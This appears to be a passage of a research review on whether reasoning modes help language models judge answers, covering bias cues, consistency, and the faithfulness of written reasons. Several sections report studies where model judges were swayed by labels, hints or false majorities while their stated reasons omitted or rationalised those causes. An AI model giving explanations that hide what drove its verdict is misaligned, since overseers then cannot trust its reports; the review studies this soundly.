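The cleanest tests switch thinking on and off in the same model, and in these tests thinking usually helps a little. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) used 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. Thinking raised GPT-5's accuracy by 3.4 points and Claude Opus 4's by 2.5. Nearly all of Opus 4's gain came from logical reasoning questions rather than reading comprehension. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, thinking improved 18 of 30 models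 and added 2.3 points on average. The losses, of up to 11 points, came largely from models declining to answer more often rather than getting more answers wrong.

Small average gains can hide losses on particular kinds of question. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) asked models trick questions, such as whether to walk or sail to a dock 100 metres away where someone will repair your boat. Thinking raised the scores of both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by about 3 points. But GPT-5.4 lost 26.7 points on questions about everyday physics, and Opus 4.6 lost 20 on questions that depend on the scope of a word. These losses may well be noise, because each category has only five questions. The reported totals imply three attempts at each question, so the losses amount to four and three answers out of 15.

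In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) found a loss on a much larger sample when they asked models whether strings of letters read the same forwards and backwards. With thinking on, Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy fell from 95.2% to 88.6%, about 53 more mistakes in 800 questions, while Gemma4-31B was essentially unaffected. People can check such a string letter by letter and say each step aloud, so the human experiments don't suggest that thinking in words would hurt them. Liu and colleagues expected their method to miss some failures of this kind, because psychologists choose tasks that are interesting to study in people.

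## Model judges with reasoning switched on and off

Researchers have also tested whether reasoning helps models that act as judges. Some switch a single model's thinking mode on and off, and others compare models that reason with similar models that don't.

### Three small judges

Jayarao and colleagues tested three small Qwen 3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), with thinking switched on and off. The models judged pairs of answers from RewardBench, a public test that labels one answer in each pair as better. The pairs cover easy chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Each model judged every pair in both orders, with the same prompt in both modes. The table shows accuracy with thinking off and then on, where guessing would give 50%. The last column shows the 4B model with thinking off and a written rubric in the prompt.

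| Kind of pair | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 4B, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy chat | 64.0% → 83.0% | 86.5% → 93.0% | 95.1% → 96.1% | 93.2% |
| Hard chat | 44.5% → 46.6% | 46.6% → 60.1% | 60.1% → 78.8% | 68.9% |
| Safety | 47.8% → 48.1% | 71.6% → 71.7% | 84.2% → 87.7% | 95.3% |
| Reasoning | 51.5% → 70.3% | 65.8% → 86.9% | 77.1% → 96.1% | 78.5% |

Thinking cut the 4B model's errors on reasoning pairs from 23 to 4 in 100. The model gained only one point on easy chat, where it had fewer than five points left to gain. The smallest model, which did poorly on easy chat, improved there by 19 points but gained almost nothing on hard chat, where it did worse than chance in both modes. Thinking seems to help most when a model can reason usefully about a pair but doesn't get it right without thinking. Hogarth's trade-off for people predicts a similar pattern.

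An average gain also hides pairs that thinking spoiled. For the 4B model, thinking corrected 22.5% of hard chat pairs and spoiled 4.0%. On safety, it corrected 6.2% and spoiled 2.7%, and on easy chat it corrected 2.7% and spoiled 1.8%. (The same breakdown for reasoning pairs implies an accuracy of 81.6% without thinking, which conflicts with the 77.1% that the paper gives elsewhere.)

The researchers repeated the comparison in 23 languages, using a fifth of the pairs from a multilingual version of the test. Thinking raised the 4B model's accuracy on reasoning pairs and hard chat in every language. On easy chat, accuracy fell in 12 languages, rose in 10 and stayed the same in one. The largest fall was in simplified Chinese, from 96.3% to 85.2%. With so few pairs per language, most of these changes are probably due to chance, but there is no sign that thinking helps on easy chat outside English.

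### Rubrics and free reasoning

Safety was the one category in which another method clearly beat thinking. With a rubric and thinking off, the 4B model scored 95.3%, against 87.7% with thinking on and no rubric. The 1.7B model scored 84.5% and 71.7%. The paper states that rubrics did better at every size, but in its own results the rubric lowered the 0.6B model's accuracy on safety from 47.8% to 44.0%.

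Jayarao and colleagues attribute the advantage to the fact that safety judgments depend on a policy. The safety rubrics define what a proper refusal contains and penalise answers that hedge, repeat harmful content or refuse a harmless request. A judge without the rubric has to guess what the policy allows, and more reasoning does not reveal a policy that is missing from the prompt.

Reasoning pairs showed the opposite pattern, with the rubric raising the 4B model's accuracy by only 1.5 points and thinking raising it by 19. A judge can apply the right standard, that correct solutions are better than incorrect ones, and still be unable to tell which solution is correct without working through the steps. A reference answer written by a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had an intermediate effect, with accuracy of 85.7% on reasoning pairs and 90.0% on safety pairs.

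A rubric gives a judge a standard it lacks, while thinking helps it check against a standard it already knows. The two could well complement each other, but no judge in the main results had both. Rating every attribute of their courses did not help Wilson and Schooler's students, who had not been told how much each attribute should count, whereas the safety rubrics did set out what mattered.

With thinking on, the 4B model used 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation as it did for a direct verdict. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt instead took 7 to 9 times as much and gave a smaller gain on hard chat (69.4%).

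### Consistency under six cues

Jayarao and colleagues then added cues to a sample of 1,000 pairs and counted how many of the 4B model's verdicts stayed the same. They swapped the order of the answers, claimed that 90% of people preferred one answer, or attributed an answer to "Qwen3", "ChatGPT" or a human expert. Other cues linked an answer to a demographic group or added an irrelevant sentence about volunteering at an animal shelter. For the length cue, another model padded the worse answer, but only in pairs whose answers can be verified. The table shows consistency first with thinking off, then with thinking on.

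| Cue | Easy chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order swapped | 95.3% → 95.3% | 72.8% → 80.0% | 88.9% → 93.4% | 76.4% → 96.4% |
| Majority claim | 92.2% → 93.4% | 79.2% → 84.4% | 90.3% → 93.7% | 84.5% → 95.5% |
| Named source | 97.7% → 96.9% | 85.7% → 83.7% | 94.9% → 95.7% | 86.5% → 96.6% |
| Demographic group | 95.5% → 95.4% | 79.3% → 87.9% | 92.3% → 93.9% | 84.0% → 95.6% |
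| Irrelevant sentence | 94.7% → 95.4% | 84.1% → 89.1% | 93.6% → 94.0% | 84.4% → 96.6% |
| Padding | not tested | 59.5% → 71.9% | not tested | 88.3% → 95.1% |

Consistency rose in 18 of the 22 cells, so the paper overstates the improvement by describing it as consistent across all cues and categories. Three of the four exceptions are on easy chat, where the judge was already steady. The fourth is on hard chat, where naming an answer's source changed slightly more verdicts with thinking on than off. Padding remained the most effective cue on hard chat, changing 28% of verdicts even when the judge reasoned first.

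Consistency rose most on reasoning pairs, from 76.4% to 96.4%, but mostly because accuracy improved. When swapping the answers changes the verdict, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, so the number of errors limits how many verdicts can change. With thinking on, the judge made 3.9 errors per 100 verdicts on reasoning pairs, or 7.8 per 100 pairs judged twice, so consistency had to be at least about 92%. With thinking off, it made 45.9 errors per 100 pairs judged twice, so consistency could have been as low as 54%. Hard chat is more informative, because even with thinking on the judge made enough errors there that consistency could have been as low as 58%.

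The judge's answers also contained some randomness. Lukassen and colleagues subtracted this kind of randomness, but Jayarao and colleagues did not. Thinking may have reduced the randomness as well as the effect of the cues, and the table does not separate the two reductions.

### False majorities and false experts

Comparisons of reasoning models with non-reasoning models give less clear results. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 and its closest non-reasoning relative, DeepSeek-V3, as well as Llama 3.3 and R1-70b, a version of Llama 3.3 that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. They also tested GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering and has no reasoning counterpart in the study.

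Wang and colleagues tested the judges on four sets of answer pairs, with one answer in each pair marked as preferred, and four sets of university-level exam questions with ten options each. They added a sentence claiming either that most people favoured a wrong answer or that an authority did. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each judge gained or lost with this sentence added.

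| Cue and question set | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3.3 | R1-70b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False majority, Emerton pairs | −11 | −45 | −36 | −56 | −44 |
| False majority, Orca pairs | −7 | −36 | −17 | −32 | −35 |
| False majority, Python pairs | −7 | −30 | −16 | −30 | −12 |
| False majority, Truthy pairs | −4 | −19 | −13 | −28 | −20 |
| False authority, mathematics | −10 | −27 | −3 | −12 | −19 |
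| False authority, chemistry | −15 | −31 | −13 | −20 | −2 |
| False authority, history | +1 | −18 | −17 | −17 | −32 |
| False authority, psychology | −2 | −12 | −12 | −6 | −26 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models tend to be more vulnerable to majority claims and are no more robust than other models. Their figures for preference pairs support this only in comparison with GPT-4o, which lost the least accuracy on every set. DeepSeek-R1 lost less than DeepSeek-V3 on all four sets, and R1-70b lost less than Llama 3.3 on all but Orca.

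The count of seven out of eight may be too high. Llama 3.3's accuracy reportedly fell by 30 points on the Python pairs and 28 on the Truthy pairs, while only 23% and 19% of its verdicts changed. These figures can't all be right, because a verdict can't go from right to wrong without changing. If the shares of changed verdicts are correct, Llama 3.3 lost at most 19 points on the Truthy pairs, slightly less than R1-70b, and the count drops to six out of eight.

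Reasoning models did not consistently resist false authority better on exam questions. DeepSeek-R1 lost less accuracy than DeepSeek-V3, or the same amount, in every subject, but R1-70b lost more than Llama 3.3 in three of the four. DeepSeek-R1 may have been harder to mislead because it could already answer the questions confidently. Without any cue, it got 92–97% of the mathematics questions right across the experiments, compared with 54–60% for DeepSeek-V3.

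Majority claims hardly affected accuracy on the exam questions. The five judges lost an average of 4 points in mathematics and at most 2 in the other subjects, and the reasoning models lost less than their non-reasoning counterparts in only three of eight comparisons. These figures are unreliable. Both reasoning models have identical results for history and psychology, which looks like a copying mistake. R1-70b's accuracy on mathematics without any cue ranges from 37% to 57% between experiments, so a difference of a few points means little.

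Wang and colleagues also report that reasoning models prefer whichever answer comes last, though this preference was stronger in DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason, than in DeepSeek-R1, which does. On the Emerton pairs, DeepSeek-V3 was right 93% of the time when the better answer came last and 39% when it came first, compared with 85% and 60% for DeepSeek-R1. The gap was also smaller for DeepSeek-R1 on the other three sets. When the researchers inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers, DeepSeek models chose the later answer more often. The researchers suggest that these models learned from texts in which reasoning leads up to a final answer, so the models treat whatever follows such a phrase as the conclusion.

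Irrelevant sentences, such as a remark that an answer "will go hiking this weekend", did less harm to the reasoning models. When attached to the better answer, they lowered DeepSeek-V3's score by 30 points on the Emerton pairs and 20 on the Orca pairs. They lowered the score of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, by 12 and 6 points, respectively. By contrast, people who expect to justify their judgments tend to give irrelevant details more weight.

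### Whether the human rule fits

Among people, written reasons seem to help when someone can state and check them. The gains in Jayarao and colleagues' experiment fit this pattern well. Turning reasoning on raised judges' scores by about 20 points at every model size on reasoning pairs, where the judge can go through a solution step by step. It raised them by at most 3.5 points on safety pairs, where the standard was a policy the judge could not see.

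Majority claims roughly fit the rule. They harmed judgments far more on preference pairs than on exam questions, so judges seem to resist social pressure better when they can work out the answer. But the formats also differed in the number of wrong answers. A pair has only one, while an exam question has nine, which may leave more of a judge's attention on the question.

False authority does not fit the rule. Its average effect on accuracy ranged from a gain of 8 points to a loss of 1 on preference pairs, but it lowered accuracy by 11 to 17 points on exam questions. Under the rule, judges should be better protected on exam questions, because these have checkable answers. A citation may look like a checkable ground, however. A judge can write "a well-known chemist gives answer A" as a reason, but it cannot look up whether the chemist said so, and it would need to know enough chemistry to reject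 the claim. In one chemistry question that Wang and colleagues examined, DeepSeek-R1 reached the right option and then switched to the one the false authority supported.

### Why a switch is better evidence than two models

For majority claims, reasoning looks harmful when DeepSeek-R1 is compared with GPT-4o but helpful when it is compared with DeepSeek-V3. Models also differ in size, training texts and knowledge, any of which could change how they respond to a cue. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the direction of a bias varies between model families. Two Gemini models and Llama favoured longer answers, Claude favoured shorter ones, and GPT-4o was almost neutral. Related models differ less, but the further training that DeepSeek-R1 and R1-70b received changed more than whether they write out their reasoning.

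Switching thinking on and off in one model keeps its training and knowledge the same, so any difference in verdicts must come from something the switch changes. However, turning thinking off does not necessarily remove all reasoning. *Thinking Inertia: LLMs Keep Thinking When Told Not To* (2026) examined whether four models with such a switch stop reasoning when it is off, including Qwen3-4B, the model behind most of Jayarao and colleagues' results. If a judge still writes some reasoning before its verdict with thinking off, the comparison understates the effect of reasoning.

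The "on" setting also produces different amounts of reasoning in different companies' models. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared the two settings in five leading models and found that a Claude model used 33 tokens of reasoning per question on average, while Qwen3.5 used 2,639. Comparing on and off within each model is still fair, but a larger effect in one model may only mean that it wrote more.

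Researchers can also change the prompt, asking the judge either to explain itself before the verdict or to give only the verdict. Feng and colleagues compared the two prompts by measuring how often a judge's preferences contradicted one another. On easy pairs, most judges became less consistent when they could not explain first. On hard pairs, weaker judges such as Qwen3-30B also became less consistent, but a few of the strongest, such as DeepSeek-V3, stayed about as consistent or improved slightly.

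This seems to conflict with Jayarao and colleagues, who found the largest gains on difficult pairs, but their pairs were probably difficult in a different way. Every hard pair in RewardBench has one answer labeled as better, and a capable judge can often identify it by checking carefully. Even graduate-level people often disagreed about Feng and colleagues' hard pairs, so fewer of those pairs may have had a clearly better answer. In that case, explaining might help only judges too weak to compare the answers reliably without it.

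### Judgments of taste

The rule from experiments on people predicts that reasoning should harm judgments of taste. *How LLMs See Creativity* (Orwig and Beaty, 2026) provides the closest test for models. Three models rated the creativity of 992 computer-generated images and 1,500 hand-drawn sketches from 1 to 5, once with thinking off and once with thinking on. Trained people had already rated the same pictures. The table shows the correlation between each model's ratings and the people's, with thinking off and on.

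| Model | Computer-generated images | Hand-drawn sketches |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.636 → 0.648 | 0.550 → 0.544 |
| GLM-5v Turbo | 0.572 → 0.570 | 0.462 → 0.444 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.637 → 0.562 | 0.535 → 0.470 |

Thinking made almost no difference to Kimi and GLM and lowered Qwen's agreement with people on both sets. Each set had about a thousand pictures or more, so Qwen's losses are unlikely to be chance, but they come from only one model and are far smaller than the jam tasters' loss of agreement with the experts. The result is better described as a lack of benefit than as harm.

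Thinking did change many individual ratings. A model's ratings with thinking on and off correlated at only 0.51 to 0.76. For Kimi and GLM, reasoning apparently moved some ratings closer to people's and about equally moved others further away. Orwig and Beaty also sorted the sentences in the models' reasoning by subject. Models that wrote more about an image's quality, such as its composition and polish, tended to rate it higher than people did, and those that wrote more about originality tended to rate it lower. Judges may give extra weight to whatever they happen to write about, but a model might equally write about polish because it already liked the picture.

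Reasoning reduced accuracy more in judges trained to assess fiction. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) trained small models on 43,827 pairs of stories from a Reddit forum, counting the story with clearly more upvotes as the better one. Models trained to name the better story without giving reasons agreed with the readers on 78% of new pairs. Models trained to write reasons first agreed on 72%, though larger versions reached 74%. The models that wrote reasons had learned to imitate reasons written by GPT-4.1, which could explain the loss, and a judge that developed its own way of reasoning might not have the same problem.

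Some untrained judges also had to explain themselves before giving a verdict, and they were more often right when their explanations discussed the plot. Most features of the explanations, though, had hardly any relation to whether the verdict was right. If models find plots as hard to put into words as Sieck and colleagues' students did, reasoning about stories may help when it discusses the plot and do little otherwise.

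*Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested judges on 1,800 pairs of creative texts from which the researchers had removed grammatical and factual errors and large differences in length. Fourteen general-purpose models averaged 53.9% accuracy, close to guessing, and those with built-in reasoning, such as OpenAI's o3, did no better than the others. But one small model trained to write reasons before scoring reached 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. The paper concludes that judging taste well may require reasoning.

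That conclusion is based on a single model. The paper tested two other models of the same type, which scored between 50.3% and 62.6%, not far from the 52.7% average of models that give a score without reasoning. If reasoning were the cause, all three should have done well. The successful model's result may come from its particular training, and the experiment did not include a version with the same training but no reasoning.

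Moral questions also lack agreed answers. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* measured how far its five models agreed with each other, on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Overall agreement was nearly the same in the two modes, at 0.78 and 0.79. On the 21 scenarios that had divided the models most, it rose from 0.08 to 0.23 with thinking on, but this rise could be due to chance, given the number of comparisons. Thinking made the verdicts of three models depend less on the demographic details of the people in the scenarios, and it made no model's verdicts depend on them more. So thinking may remove some inconsistencies without bringing judges any closer to a correct verdict or to what people think.

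Reasoning helps more clearly when an answer has a flaw that the judge can find. In *Judging the Judges*, asking for step-by-step reasoning was the best single remedy for three judges on LLMBar, a set of pairs of answers designed to mislead judges. On MT-Bench's more open-ended conversations, it gave only one of five judges a statistically significant improvement.

### Consistent verdicts can still be biased

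Wang and colleagues' results for the Orca pairs show that a judge can be more consistent than another and also more biased. When given a false claim about the majority's view, the reasoning model R1-70b kept 63% of its verdicts and Llama 3.3 kept 51%, so R1-70b was more robust by this measure. But R1-70b lost 35 points of accuracy, while Llama 3.3 lost 32.

The two measures together reveal which way the verdicts moved. With only two answers, every changed verdict goes either from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The sum of the two shares is the share of changed verdicts, and the difference between them is the loss of accuracy:

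- Llama 3.3: 49% changed and 32 points lost, so 40.5% went from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right.
- R1-70b: 37% changed and 35 points lost, so 36% went from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right.

The claim always favoured the wrong answer, so changes from wrong to right went against it and were probably mostly chance. Llama 3.3 made more of these changes, which lowered its consistency. R1-70b changed fewer verdicts overall, but almost every change was towards the answer the claim favoured. Its higher consistency came from less randomness, and the claim influenced it no less than it influenced Llama 3.3.

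Cues can also appear to have little effect on a judge that is close to guessing. In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) rewrote the worse answer in each pair to include features that judges tend to favour, such as novelty. A tiny Qwen model's error rate rose from 38.7% to 49.3% on mathematics pairs but barely changed on code pairs, from 54.5% to 54.1%. They suggest that randomness masks the effect of the cue when pairs are too hard for a judge. Comparisons between thinking on and off have the same problem whenever the two modes differ greatly in accuracy before the cue is added.

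Thinking can improve a model's performance without reducing its bias. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) tested eleven models for confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports one's own guess. Thinking mode greatly improved the models' success at the task but did not make them more likely to look for evidence against their guesses.

Model judges can give consistent scores that agree poorly with people's. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study of two small judges whose scores were highly repeatable but only weakly related to those of human raters. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) used pairs of stories, one written by a reasoning model and the other by a model without reasoning. A model judge preferred the reasoning model's story in 59 of 60 pairs, while human readers preferred it 55% of the time and often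 disagreed with each other. The judge's preference held across five versions of the judge. The judge also tended to give higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, but sentence length was less related to readers' preferences.

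## Whether a model judge's reasons show what moved its verdict

In Spamann and Klöhn's experiment, court judges wrote only about law and policy, although the defendant's personal characteristics had influenced their decisions. A model judge could similarly praise an answer's clarity when a label on the answer had changed its verdict. Researchers can test for this by adding a cue such as a label, checking whether the verdict changes, and searching the written reasons for mention of the cue.

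### Labels that the reasons never mention

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) ran this test on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of questions and explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench. To each text they attached a sentence about its origin, saying, for example, that a human expert or a language model had written it, or that it dated from 1950 or 2025. They assigned these labels regardless of the texts' real origins, then swapped them.

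When the first explanation was labeled "2025" and the second "1950", GPT-4o chose the first in 72 of 100 pairs. With the labels swapped, it chose the first in 42, a difference of 30 percentage points. The table shows this difference for each pair of labels.

| Favoured label, and the label it competed with | GPT-4o, explanations | Gemini, explanations | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
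| 2025, against 1950 | 30 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Human expert, against unknown source | 18 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Human, against unknown source | 7 | 3 | 14 | 6 |
| Human, against language model | 4 | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| Language model, against unknown source | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The paper defines its measure as the share of verdicts that changed, but these figures are net differences, so more verdicts may have changed than they suggest. If 35 verdicts moved towards the newer label and 5 moved away from it, 40 changed but the table would show 30. The smallest differences are weak evidence individually. Even if only five verdicts changed, all in the same direction, that would happen by chance about one time in 16. But all 17 differences fit the same ranking, which is harder to attribute to chance.

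The written reasons never mentioned a label. The paper's summary calls such mentions rare, but its results show none. The 17 comparisons cover 3,400 verdicts, or 1,700 pairs, and swapping the labels must have changed the verdict in at least 180 pairs. In all of these cases the judges explained their choice by qualities such as clarity, fluency or completeness.

The prompt probably contributed to this omission. It instructed the judge to consider correctness and clarity, then briefly explain why the chosen response was better, not what had influenced the choice. A label does not make a response better, so a judge could leave it out and still follow the instructions. The prompt also required the choice before the reason, so the judge was explaining a verdict it had already given.

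Some of the labels are partly relevant. A judge that can't check an explanation of how vaccines work might reasonably trust an expert more than an unknown source, and a text from 2025 more than one from 1950. That would excuse some of the changed verdicts, but it makes leaving the label out of the stated reasons harder to excuse, because a judge with a good reason for using the label could have included it.

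Tapwal and colleagues looked for a different sign of rationalisation, an explanation that changes with a label while the verdict stays the same. They had five small models compare two paraphrases of the same summary, with and without labels for the kind of system that produced each. Even when the verdict did not change, the explanations differed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1.

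This figure is hard to believe. Under the paper's formula, two unrelated texts would score about 0.5, so two explanations of one verdict should score well below that. In a later test of the same models with the same kind of measure, such explanations scored 0.14 to 0.18 with a plain prompt. The explanations probably did change, but the experiment doesn't reliably measure how much.

### Hints in exam questions

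Researchers call a model's stated reasoning faithful if it accurately describes the factors behind the answer. Most research on faithfulness uses exam questions rather than judging tasks. Researchers usually add a hint to the question, such as a remark that the user believes the answer is B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts the history of these tests. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that suggested answers and patterns in the position of correct answers swayed models whose reasoning did not mention them. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer, on average,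 than reasoning that acknowledged it, so the length of an explanation does not show that it is complete.

Young repeated the six-hint test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions, and the hints changed their answers in 10,276 cases. Depending on the model, they acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than model size did. The models least often acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) and hints about what the user believed (53.9%).

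The rate also depends on where one looks. Young found words referring to the hint in about 87.5% of the thinking texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) sorted 10,506 such cases by both texts:

- The thinking and the answer both mentioned the hint in 32.4% of cases.
- Only the thinking mentioned it in 55.4%.
- Only the answer mentioned it in 0.5%.
- Neither mentioned it in 11.8%.

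These figures are so close to Young's that the two papers may be based largely on the same runs. If so, they count as one result.

The high rate for thinking texts comes from a keyword search, which is a generous test. A model that writes "the user thinks it is B, but I should check" has mentioned the hint without admitting that it affected the answer. Young reports that three automatic methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases produced rates up to 12.9 points apart, and that two of the methods agreed hardly more often than chance on hints about the user's belief.

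The short reasons in *The Silent Judge* correspond to the final answers in these tests, which often don't mention the hint. Marioriyad and colleagues did not examine any thinking that Gemini may have produced before its reply, so the label might have appeared there. Even so, an acknowledgement rate of zero is far below 28.6%. A study of DeepSeek-R1 that Young cites suggests one possible explanation. Cornish and Rogers gave the model 445 logical puzzles, and it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model may need to comment on a hint only when it conflicts with what the model has worked out. A label that favours one of two good stories rarely conflicts with anything, so a judge can follow it without discussing it.

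### Reading a judge's thinking

Wang and colleagues read the thinking texts of DeepSeek-R1 and R1-70b to find out how false claims about what the majority chose affected them. In their description, the judge first evaluates the answers independently, then encounters the claim, finds that it conflicts with its evaluation, and reworks its criteria until they support the majority's choice. They compare this to how people respond to social pressure.

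In their example, the question is what Corelli has a passion for. Both answers say music and romance. Answer A adds that this is evident from the context, and answer B states it in one sentence. The prompt also includes the claim that 90% of people think A is better, although B is the preferred answer in the data. In the condensed transcript, the judge first writes that the answers contain the same facts and that it should go by completeness. It then writes that 90% preferred A, "suggesting I'm missing something". After comparing the answers again, it writes that A offers context and evidence while B offers none, and concludes that A is more comprehensive.

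Unlike in *The Silent Judge*, the judge here openly names the cue. It treats the majority as evidence that it has overlooked something, which would be reasonable if the claim were true. The rationalisation, if there is any, lies in the next step, where the judge finds a quality in A that it had not credited before. But the judge had named completeness as its standard before it mentioned the majority, and it still applied that standard at the end. Only its assessment of which answer was more complete had changed. A final explanation based only on completeness would make the verdict look independent of the majority, because it would leave out the remark that prompted the second look.

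In a second transcript, DeepSeek-R1 defers to an authority on a question about the effects of Tsar Alexander II's emancipation of the serfs, which the paper's text mislabels as a chemistry question. Its reasoning includes an objection to the option that serfs abandoned farming, since most were tied to the land, and some support for four other options. It then chooses the farming option because a Harvard professor supposedly endorsed it, but writes that it is not confident.

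Transcripts like these show that the judge noticed the cue and where its stated preference changed. The remark about the 90% could have influenced the conclusion that follows it, but the transcript can't show that it did. The judge might have preferred A anyway, since many judges favor answers with more context.

The majority claim often didn't affect DeepSeek-R1's wrong verdicts, as a calculation from Wang and colleagues' figures shows. With the claim in the prompt, the model was wrong on 63% of the Emerton pairs. The drop in its accuracy and the share of verdicts that changed imply that it got 26% wrong with or without the claim, and 37% wrong only with it. So the claim made no difference to about four in ten of its wrong verdicts on those pairs, and to about seven in ten on the Truthy pairs. Because the claim was in the prompt for all of these verdicts, someone who reads the thinking behind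 one of them can't conclude that the claim caused the error just because it was there.

The examples also can't show how common the sequence is, because Wang and colleagues publish only one shortened transcript for each kind of cue, with their own labels for the stages, and don't report how many transcripts followed the same course. A judge also may not write down everything that influences it. One that favours whichever answer comes last could compare the answers carefully for a page without mentioning their order.

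Changing the text and seeing whether the verdict changes gives better evidence than only reading the text. Researchers could run the Corelli pair without the claim, or delete the remark about the 90% from the thinking and let the model continue from there. Lanham and colleagues ran similar tests on earlier Claude models by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it, and checking whether the answer changed. According to Young, the answer depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

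### Score first or reasons first

A simpler way to test whether reasons affect a score is to compare scores given before the reasons with scores given after them, since a score cannot depend on reasons written after it. If the scores are the same in both orders, the reasons probably do not affect them, but if they differ, writing the reasons first changed the scores.

Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*, made this comparison with models from 2023. The models scored 25 sets of computer-written dialogues from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems), and every set contained at least one problem, such as repetition or contradiction. In one version the models gave only a score, in another a score followed by reasons, and in a third the reasons followed by a score. These are the average scores with one of the two prompt formats that the researchers tried:

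| Model | Score only | Score, then reasons | Reasons, then score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | 4.03 | 4.66 | 5.78 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 3.13 | 3.26 | 5.34 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 6.74 | 7.69 | 7.54 |

The difference between the first two columns can only come from the instruction that reasons would follow, or from chance. The difference between the last two columns shows the effect of order, which was 2.08 points for the older GPT-4 and slightly negative for the newer one.

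The older GPT-4 gave similar reasons in both orders, although its scores differed by about two points. A reader who saw only the reasons could not have told whether the score was 3 or 5. This is a modest kind of rationalisation, in which the reasons are compatible with the score but do not lead to it.

It is less clear why the scores rose. The prompt contained special rules, one of which told the models to weigh the number of issues more heavily than their impact. A model that lists the issues first can count them, while one that scores first has to guess the number. In a further test on one set of dialogues, removing the rules lowered most scores and shrank the differences between the versions, which fits this explanation. Chen and colleagues did not compare the scores with human ones, so the experiment shows that reasons can change a score, but not that the change is in the right direction.

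Jia, Komma and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement*, did have human ratings. They asked Falcon-7B, a small model, to rate conversations between customers and an automated assistant. Its ratings had a rank correlation with people's of 0.10 when it rated first, which is close to useless, and 0.23 when it analysed first. When it rated first, it called nearly all the conversations unsatisfactory, and it was right 59% of the time because 59% of them were. Analysing first raised this to 67%.

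However, the two prompts differed in more than order. The analysis prompt told the model to examine the user's goal, the user's feedback, and the system's responses and feedback, while the rating prompt only asked for an explanation. Some or all of the gain may come from this list. Jia and colleagues also found that when the model rated first, its reasons did not always fit the rating. In those cases the model was not rationalising its rating, or at least not successfully, since a rationalisation would support the rating.

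*Order Matters in Hallucination* (2024) found that, outside judging too, models sometimes answered general questions differently depending on whether they gave the answer or the reasoning first. In Zhang and colleagues' test with lists of criteria, giving the verdict first was often more accurate than giving the reasoning first. Among people, writing reasons first made a clear difference in Liu's case of the poor motorcyclist.

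Tapwal and colleagues tested the combined effect of having the judge write notes before scoring and barring it from changing them. One version of their prompt asked for a verdict and a short explanation. A second added four criteria, including completeness and fluency. A third used the locked notes, which were their proposed remedy. Padding one summary with redundant text moved 4 to 11% of verdicts towards that summary with the plain prompt, 9 to 14% with the criteria and at most 2% with the locked notes. Rewriting one summary in a more confident tone had nearly the same effects.

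Reasoning through criteria may not be why the judges were easier to sway. The paper's text describes notes and scores that come before the verdict, but the criteria prompt it prints puts the verdict before the explanation. If the researchers used the printed prompt, the judges did not reason before deciding and only read a list of words like "completeness", which a padded summary can appear to satisfy.

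The result for locked notes is more encouraging, but these pairs could not show whether the judges notice when one summary is better, as a useful judge must. Most of the pairs were paraphrases of equal quality, and the judges with locked notes called 82 to 94% of unlabelled pairs ties. A judge that answers "tie" is hard to sway, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the judges with criteria called 71 to 84% of the pairs ties and were the easiest to sway. The researchers acknowledge that the paper reports no margins of error.

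Judges that think before they reply complicate the comparison, because they may have reasoned at length before giving a score even when the prompt puts the score first. The explanation after the score can then summarise reasons that influenced it, or leave them out. A fair test of order has to turn the thinking off, or compare the score with both the thinking and the explanation.

Putting the reasons before the verdict does not guarantee that they influence it either. A judge may lean towards one answer as soon as it reads the prompt, then write reasons that support it.

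### Leaving out a cause and making a verdict worse

*The Silent Judge* is good evidence that a judge's reasons leave out the cause of its verdict, but it is no evidence that writing reasons makes the verdict worse. Its judges wrote their reasons after choosing, so the reasons cannot have affected the choice, and the experiment had no comparison group of judges who gave no reasons.

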